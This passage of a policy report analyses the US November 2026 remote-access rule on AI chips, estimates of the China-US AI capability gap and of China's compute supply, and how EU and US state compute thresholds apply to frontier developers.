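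It also covers indirect access. If a company in Singapore rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a customer in China, the supplier may need a licence just as if the Chinese customer had rented them. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence, whoever exported the chips. One that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

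### Checking who the customer is

A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about one megawatt before cooling and can fit into a corner of an ordinary data centre, so compute is not always as easy to detect as Section 1 described. Satellite images will not reveal who is renting the cluster. BIS relies instead on the companies that sell or operate the chips.

The seller has to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so that a Chinese company cannot hide its involvement by creating a new subsidiary. If the data centre does not provide the evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. To avoid liability, a chipmaker may find it simplest to refuse customers with complicated ownership, including some with no connection to China.

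The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on social media. The supplier must give BIS certain information to use the exemption, and a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese retail and social media companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for a major part of their business. But the same chips can train a language model, and it is hard for outsiders to detect when they are used this way.

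This rule does not cover chips inside the United States. National Law Review points out that nobody has exported them, so nothing in the rule's text prevents a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia. Washington would have more authority over such a data centre than over one in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, yet the rule lets the American operator rent chips to Chinese companies and stops the Malaysian operator from doing so.

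Lawyers also doubt whether BIS has the authority to restrict rentals. The agency used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but that alone did not make it law.

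BIS now argues that its 2023 headquarters rule already forbade some of these rentals, because a chip in Malaysia can be "for" a Chinese company that is its exclusive or primary user. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, but they could still frighten operators who thought they were obeying the law. The claims also make the 12 million limit less of a safe harbour than it seems. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) raises the question of whether a Chinese customer can still rent "bare-metal" servers, which are whole machines not shared with other customers. If such a customer counts as the primary user, even a small rental could be illegal.

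### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

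Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports, but they must still observe the limit on Chinese customers. The exemption may have a practical justification, since BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. However, it means that two neighbouring data centres buying identical chips can face different licence requirements because of their owners' nationality.

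The table compares three buyers under each version of the rules. The operator in Johor is Malaysian-owned, and none of the three is a front for a Chinese company.

| Rules | Malaysian operator in Johor | American cloud firm in Johor | National AI project in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| October 2023 | No licence needed; renting to Chinese customers seemed legal | No licence needed; renting to Chinese customers seemed legal | No licence needed |
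| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | About 1,700 H100s a year without a licence; larger purchases under a national quota or special approval | With approved status, up to 7% of the firm's worldwide AI compute in Malaysia | National quota of about 50,000 H100s, or up to twice that with security commitments |
| November 2026 | Licence to buy chips; a further licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit | No licence to buy chips if the exporter reports monthly; same limit on Chinese customers | Licence to buy chips, or rent from an exempt American company |

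The Malaysian operator loses the most under the November rule. It may have built its business on Chinese customers who can no longer rent as much, and it now needs US permission to buy chips to serve anyone else. The American operator nearby loses the same Chinese customers but can expand without waiting for permission. Banks and customers are likely to see the Malaysian data centre as a riskier investment because its chip supply is uncertain.

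American ownership may not remain an advantage, as the US president has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear what policy might follow.

Governments usually start national AI projects to avoid depending on foreign technology companies. Brazil needs an American licence to buy its own chips but not to rent them from an American company's data centre in São Paulo, so the easiest way for it to get computing power also leaves it most dependent on those companies.

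The project might still get all the chips it wants. The November rule sets no quota, and a project with no Chinese users or owners should have a good case. But A&O Shearman's summary lists no standard of review for the five countries, though it lists a presumption of approval for groups D:1 and D:4. The Diffusion Rule would at least have given Brazil a quota to plan around. A licence depends on the judgement of American officials, who could delay or refuse it to press Brazil on unrelated matters.

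The rules also divide chip designers by nationality. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless an "approved" or "authorised" company designed them. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, mainly to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, can no longer qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. A restriction aimed at China could therefore benefit established American designers if it also delays potential Israeli competitors.

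### How Malaysia has responded

Malaysia's response is the best documented among the five governments. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export advanced American AI chips or send them through the country. In November 2026, BIS put seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The trade ministry said it would not let others use Malaysia "as a channel to circumvent export controls" (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

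The government is drafting further legislation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister expects data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

These measures respond to the blacklisting, the allegations of smuggling and the new licence requirement. Still, Malaysia seems to be trying to keep its supply of chips by policing them more closely. It has strong reasons to cooperate, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse status under US export law. Malaysia is using its legal authority over data centres on its territory partly to enforce US decisions.

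The rule can require a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence when use of the chips changes. It may therefore apply to a co-location business, whose customers bring their own servers, if a customer rents computing power to a Chinese company. YTL Power, which runs data centres in Johor, says its co-location business is unaffected because it provides customers with space, electricity, cooling and connectivity.

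### The bills in Congress

BIS can reverse its rules quickly, as it did with the Diffusion Rule and the H200. Congress is considering putting some of the controls into law. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, then agreed too, according to Eastland's sources. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

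The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Eastland reports that the ban would last "at least 18 months". This could mean a permanent ban, one that expires unless Congress renews it, or one that the administration may lift after 18 months. Congress had not released the final text when she reported this, so the duration was unconfirmed.

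The ban would make little immediate difference to China's supply, since BIS already has a presumption of denying licences for Blackwell chips. It would mainly stop a president from allowing those sales by changing licensing policy, as happened with the H200. The act also contains provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips located abroad. If those provisions become law, the November rule's limit on rentals might have a stronger legal basis.

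The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. An earlier version would have forbidden ASML and others to maintain restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the current one would let them do so with US permission.

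This could affect China's capacity for longer than a ban on finished chips would. China still produces few advanced machines, so its chipmakers depend heavily on foreign equipment and on the engineers who keep it running. ASML, the most important Dutch technology company, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The Dutch government would be negotiating over that business, with the United States ready to impose the controls if the talks failed.

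## Have the export controls changed who builds frontier AI?

China is the main target of US export controls, so any effect on who builds frontier AI should be easiest to see there. American developers have stayed ahead since the controls began. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

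The controls may explain part of that lead. But they began in October 2022, before this record starts, so it can't show whether the gap was smaller before them. Any estimate of their effect has to rest on how much compute Chinese developers have and what they might have done with more.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A gap in months usually means the time since an American model first performed as well as today's best Chinese one. This is tricky to calculate because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely get the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it will misstate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to each country's results.

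The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), fitted lines of this kind when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method comes from psychological and educational testing and treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

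p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of successes and failures. It found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high.

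DeepSeek's own tests had put the model roughly level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers everywhere practise for public tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

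Claims that China has caught up tend to rely on tests that don't distinguish well between the best models. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed US models by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 to 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. When scores are this close, a two-point difference could represent a few weeks of progress or many months.

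In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, had beaten the best American models at front-end coding in the evaluator Arena's rankings. A week after the model's release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its preliminary results covered only cyber skills, where Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

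Evaluators disagree more about whether the gap is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind the closed models at the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. By late November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. However, Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A gap of four to eight months seems well supported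 for most of 2026, but it seems unclear whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

### Where does China's compute come from?

Chinese developers use chips from Chinese companies, legally imported chips, smuggled chips, and chips they rent abroad. As noted earlier, Epoch AI estimates that legal imports and domestic chips together totaled about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, breaks down this legal supply. It counts 790,000 Nvidia chips bought before the October 2023 rules and projects another 1.9 million for 2024 and 2025, along with 1.9 million Huawei chips. These figures don't account for differences in chip speed, and the Nvidia chips were versions modified for the Chinese market. The projection for Nvidia chips may be too high, because the United States restricted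 sales of the main Nvidia model in April 2025.

Smuggled chips are harder to count, but Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

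In the best-known estimate of rented compute, the Institute for Progress expects remote access to account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports these figures in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, but does not explain how the institute reached them. Any such estimate involves some guessing, because cloud companies do not publish lists of who rents their chips. King (2026) finds in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China's total compute could rise by over 60% if Chinese customers rented a modest share of American cloud compute. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of the new total, compared with the institute's estimate of 25% for the end of 2026.

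These estimates allow a rough sum for all of China:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China or imported legally | 1,000,000 | 45% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 30% |
| Rented | 550,000 | 25% |
| Total | 2,210,000 | 100% |

The sum combines stocks from the end of 2025 with a rental share for the end of 2026, and the range for smuggling alone could put the total anywhere from 1.7 million to 3.5 million. ChinaTalk reaches a similar total by a different method, estimating that China has access to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's 20 million. It attributes most of this to domestic companies and the cloud, and less to smuggling. On either figure, all of China's developers, cloud companies and online shops together have only modestly more compute than the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using.

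Chinese factories will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for all American production. Feith, who cites those figures in a Hudson Institute piece, adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

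Memory bandwidth is part of the difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 20 for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What do Chinese developers say limits them?

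Moonshot trains its models on rented chips, mostly abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it completely loses access to the chips abroad, and that data centres in China could not make up for the loss. Its next flagship might not arrive until mid-2027, according to the Reuters story, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

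Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag, because its newest model falls further behind the frontier every month until the next one appears. If every Moonshot model were equally far behind the frontier at release, releasing one every twelve months instead of every six would put the company's newest model three months further behind on average.

The company has been looking for chips in Europe, although the November rule limits large rentals there too. The United States is the more obvious place to look. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

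Chinese developers' complaints go beyond chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing others from distilling their models. Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Nearly everything known about these delays comes from anonymous sources, and a late developer may prefer to blame American policy rather than its own engineers. But the sources also said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data, an unflattering detail that a developer would be unlikely to invent.

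The mood at China's 2026 World AI Conference was calmer. Laboratories still wanted better chips but had reorganised their work around the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which calls scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The shortage takes up engineers' time, because they have to adapt each model to run on Chinese chips. It also affects recruitment. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers in China have less freedom to try new ideas and earn about an eighth of what American laboratories pay. Moonshot also stopped taking new subscriptions for a time when its servers were nearly full, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

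### Did recent Chinese models use barred Blackwell chips?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, four of China's better-known developers had access to hardware that the controls are supposed to keep from them.

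This is thin evidence for such a large claim. DePue used to work for a competitor of these companies, and Singh's account of his post includes no documents or method that others could check. "Developing" a model on Blackwell chips could mean training it entirely on them or only running some experiments.

Even if the claim is true, it does not prove smuggling, since renting such chips abroad was apparently legal until November 2026. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. Moonshot itself reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia around the time the rental rule took effect. DePue may therefore have found a gap in the law rather than a failure to enforce it. Records of which machines ran each training job would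 settle the question, but only the developers and the companies that rent them the chips have those records.

### Why is the gap so small?

If Chinese developers have so little compute, it is puzzling that they are only about half a year behind. One possible answer is that the controls have failed, because smugglers and landlords supply all the chips that a frontier model needs. Another is that the controls bite elsewhere, leaving enough chips for a few big training runs but too few for experiments and customers. Or Chinese developers may be copying American models, so that their scores hide how far behind they would be on their own. Each answer predicts something different:

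| If the gap is small because… | …then one would expect |
|---|---|
| Smuggled and rented chips make up for the ban | Chinese training runs as large as American ones |
| Only experiments and customers go short | Good models, but few experiments, rationed service and low revenue |
| Developers copy American models | Weak results on new tests, and delays when American companies block copying |

The known Chinese training runs have been small. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 2025 and GPT-5 took about 7 × 10²⁵, about sixteen times as many. Under the lag formula, that gap corresponds to a lag of about a year. Yet in November 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking got the same score as an OpenAI model released less than seven months earlier, so something other than raw compute made up about five months of that lag.

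Copying or clever engineering could explain this, or the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels "speculative", could be wrong. A large training run does not guarantee a high score either. By another speculative estimate, xAI used a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for a Qwen model released the same month, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher.

Chinese developers probably could have trained a larger model. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast as the 8-bit numbers counted earlier. At 40% of that lower peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run the size of GPT-5's in a little over six months, and China has perhaps two hundred times that many chips. CSIS argues that China can therefore keep up for some years, until a single model needs millions of chips, if it concentrates its supply in one laboratory. So far its chips have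 been spread across many companies that have customers to serve.

This supports the view that experiments and customers get too little compute. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, which is also consistent with this view. But low revenue has other causes. Mint reports a price war in a market with over 1,100 language models, and both DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free.

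Kimi K3 also shows signs of distillation, which means training on another model's answers. American models normally refuse to help with serious hacking, so a developer who trains on their answers would learn little about it. Kimi K3 was especially weak at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, judges Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and probably six months behind overall. In *On Kimi K3* he adds that it is further behind in pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning from raw data, than in later training. This is roughly what one would expect if its developer could train on American models' answers but could not get as much compute as American developers.

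The evidence best supports an explanation that combines scarce chips and copying. China has only a little more compute than one American company, which makes it harder to believe that the controls have simply failed. That doesn't show that the controls created the American lead, because American companies also have more money, pay better and began spending heavily on chips earlier. In written testimony to Congress, Chan names both capital and compute as constraints on Chinese AI. Without the controls, Chinese developers might be level with American ones, or four months behind instead of seven.

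Better data could narrow this down. It would help to know how each Chinese developer divides its compute among final training runs, experiments and serving customers, and how much of its training data came from other companies' models. Evaluators could also test every new model on unpublished questions.

The next year may provide a rough test of how much foreign chips matter. Moonshot depends on renting them, while DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than DeepSeek, foreign chips were probably important. If both slow down equally, the fight against distillation is the more likely cause. The comparison will be messy because the switch to Huawei's chips could itself delay DeepSeek.

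### Which Chinese companies get the chips?

China's AI industry has become more crowded despite the chip shortage. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier champions and China has "a rotating cast of dozens". When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models as good as the country's best. Small developers can build on open-weight models that others have already trained, which partly makes up for having few chips.

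Large Chinese companies still have the best access to compute. According to CSIS, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were the confirmed buyers of the Nvidia chips sold before October 2023. Chinese cloud companies have since expanded across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Start-ups that rent all their compute have no chips of their own to fall back on, so the limit on foreign rentals will probably hurt companies like Moonshot more than companies like Alibaba. Some start-ups may have to rent from Chinese giants that compete with them. The US rule is meant to weaken China as a whole, but it could concentrate the country's AI development in its largest companies.

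The Chinese state influences who uses which chips, but there is little sign that it allocates them to chosen developers. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told the South China Morning Post that government-built data centres often have to use domestic hardware (*China sees glut of AI data centres*, 2024). A company that wanted to train foreign models had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere.

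Since 2022 the government has also been building a national network to share computing power. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is equivalent to only 75,000 H100 chips at the speed CSIS assumes for them.

CSIS predicts that Beijing will go further and pool enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe and its own approach to Chinese chipmakers suggest that it had no state allotment by late 2026, since a company with one would have less need to do either. DeepSeek could be receiving undisclosed help, and CSIS expects China to hide its largest clusters if it builds them.

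### Have the controls strengthened China's chip industry?

Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to choose a slower chip with unfamiliar software over one from Nvidia. Many now have to, and their orders give Huawei money and experience. By October 2025 Chinese companies were running strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon and had begun to train some models on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

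Software may be the most lasting gain. DeepSeek is rewriting the programs it built for Nvidia's CUDA software to work with Huawei's alternative, CANN. Each problem its engineers solve makes switching easier for the next company. On this view, the United States has spared Huawei from competing with Nvidia in China, and may one day face a Chinese supplier that needs nothing from abroad.

The weakness in this argument is that Huawei is short of memory and the machines that make advanced chips, both of which the controls restrict, rather than customers. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China adds little to its present output, though it probably raises Huawei's prices and encourages investment. Hugging Face describes the link between the controls and faster Chinese production as a correlation, and Beijing might have subsidised its chipmakers heavily even without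 the controls. Singh also reports that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA for training.

The ban on finished chips therefore helps Huawei find buyers, while the restrictions on equipment and memory limit how much it can sell. Up to 2026 the supply limits seem to have mattered more, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's. That forecast depends on Huawei being unable to get foreign memory. If Chinese companies learn to make enough memory themselves, the customers and software Huawei gained under the controls will become much more valuable.

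## Do compute thresholds restrain large developers or protect them?

Compute thresholds attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size, so they apply to developers who already have chips, whereas export controls affect who can get them. Thresholds may restrain powerful companies, since only rich ones can afford such large runs. But those companies can also best afford lawyers and safety teams, and critics worry that the duties mostly discourage challengers. Which view is right depends on who crosses the thresholds and what the law then requires of them.

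### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula counts only these "active" ones. With 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is

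6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A developer can check this against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, as in Section 1. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would take about 35 days to do the same work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both methods. The Commission likes training compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can easily estimate. Outsiders find it much harder to estimate, since companies rarely publish token counts or the length of training runs.

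### The thresholds in force

The example model would face extra duties in Europe but not in the United States. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer successfully contests this. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher and reserve the heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

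| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Extra duties above $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No revenue test |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | No revenue test |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Basic report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments |
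| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | As California, but report incidents within 72 hours | As California; also register and help pay for the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | As New York | As New York, with the framework required from 2028; also a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The EU threshold is more flexible than California's. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if it is as capable as those above. It can also change the threshold as technology improves. California's technology department will review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

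The state laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

### Which developers do they cover?

The lowest EU threshold, 10²³ operations, covers hundreds of models. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI had found a little over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, and developers added about two a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would now be more than 60, probably from ten to twenty developers.

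Far fewer models exceed the American threshold. Crowell & Moring counts "only a handful" now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI very likely qualify too. SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, but it could still have reached 10²⁶ operations in under five days by using all of them on one training run. A few other large technology companies may also qualify, so the heavier duties probably apply to five to ten companies.

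Some very capable models fall below these thresholds. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, was under the American threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was under even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers towards smaller training runs, which may also exempt them from regulations that apply to their American competitors.

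### Who bears the cost?

Thresholds arguably spare small developers because training runs large enough to cross them are so expensive. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so no university department or ordinary start-up will cross that line by accident. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. In Europe, companies that adapt someone else's model take on a model provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most adaptations need.

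New York and Illinois protect smaller developers in another way. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report incidents, but only large frontier developers face the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The opposing argument is about fixed costs. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) claims that large firms can absorb the costs of reporting, secure facilities and dealing with evaluators, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. Gupta and Reddie do not measure those costs, and public evidence on them is thin. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.03% for Anthropic, at the annualised revenue it had reached by early 2026. It would be a serious problem for a European start-up that had just spent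 $14 million on a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

The fixed-cost argument is therefore stronger in Europe, where the systemic-risk threshold is lower and has no revenue test. It also gets stronger as a threshold ages. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about $35 million in four years, which companies well behind the frontier will be able to afford. Unless legislators raised the threshold, it would then apply mostly to those companies, even if it had begun as a restriction on the leading developers.

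The revenue test prevents much of this, but it misses laboratories that raise billions of dollars from investors before they sell anything. Such a laboratory could train an enormous model for internal use without having to publish a safety framework. New York's original test would have covered it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act as first signed applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The final version replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

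### Reporting is not permission

Whether thresholds protect incumbents depends mainly on whether developers must report a model to the government or get its approval. Reporting takes staff time, but a newcomer can copy much of the work because the leading companies have to publish their safety frameworks. Licensing also brings delay and uncertainty. If a challenger had rented 50,000 H100s at $2 an hour each and had no other use for them, a six-month wait for permission to train would cost it almost $440 million. An established company would also have to wait, but it could earn money from its existing models in the meantime.

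A licensing authority must also decide what counts as safe. It would probably rely on the companies with the most experience of frontier models, which could then shape the rules their competitors must meet. Gupta and Reddie similarly argue that when oversight depends on evidence from systems that a few firms own, those firms influence which risks regulators take seriously.

None of the four laws requires the government to approve a model before a developer trains it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest in form, because it bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and involves no test of whether the model is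 safe. The act does not specify how to divide the costs, and an equal split would burden the smallest company most.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar registration rule and adds the audits. Auditors must have technical experts in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. Such experts are scarce, so audits may be expensive, but only companies above the revenue threshold have to buy them. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after its release. This gives the Commission power over market access, though companies don't need approval before they release a model.

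Requiring permission would also do more for safety than requiring reports, if regulators used that power well. A report may reveal that a company is about to train something dangerous, but the company can still go ahead after filing it. Someone who thinks a single training run could cause a catastrophe may reasonably accept some protection of incumbents in exchange for regulators having the power to stop that run. Present laws avoid most of this trade-off because they require little of developers.

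### What have large developers supported?

Large companies would probably ask for thresholds if thresholds protected them, and OpenAI once did. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability.

But when California legislators proposed strict rules in SB 1047 the following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed them. The bill covered models that exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required developers to be able to shut them down. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many start-ups, also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

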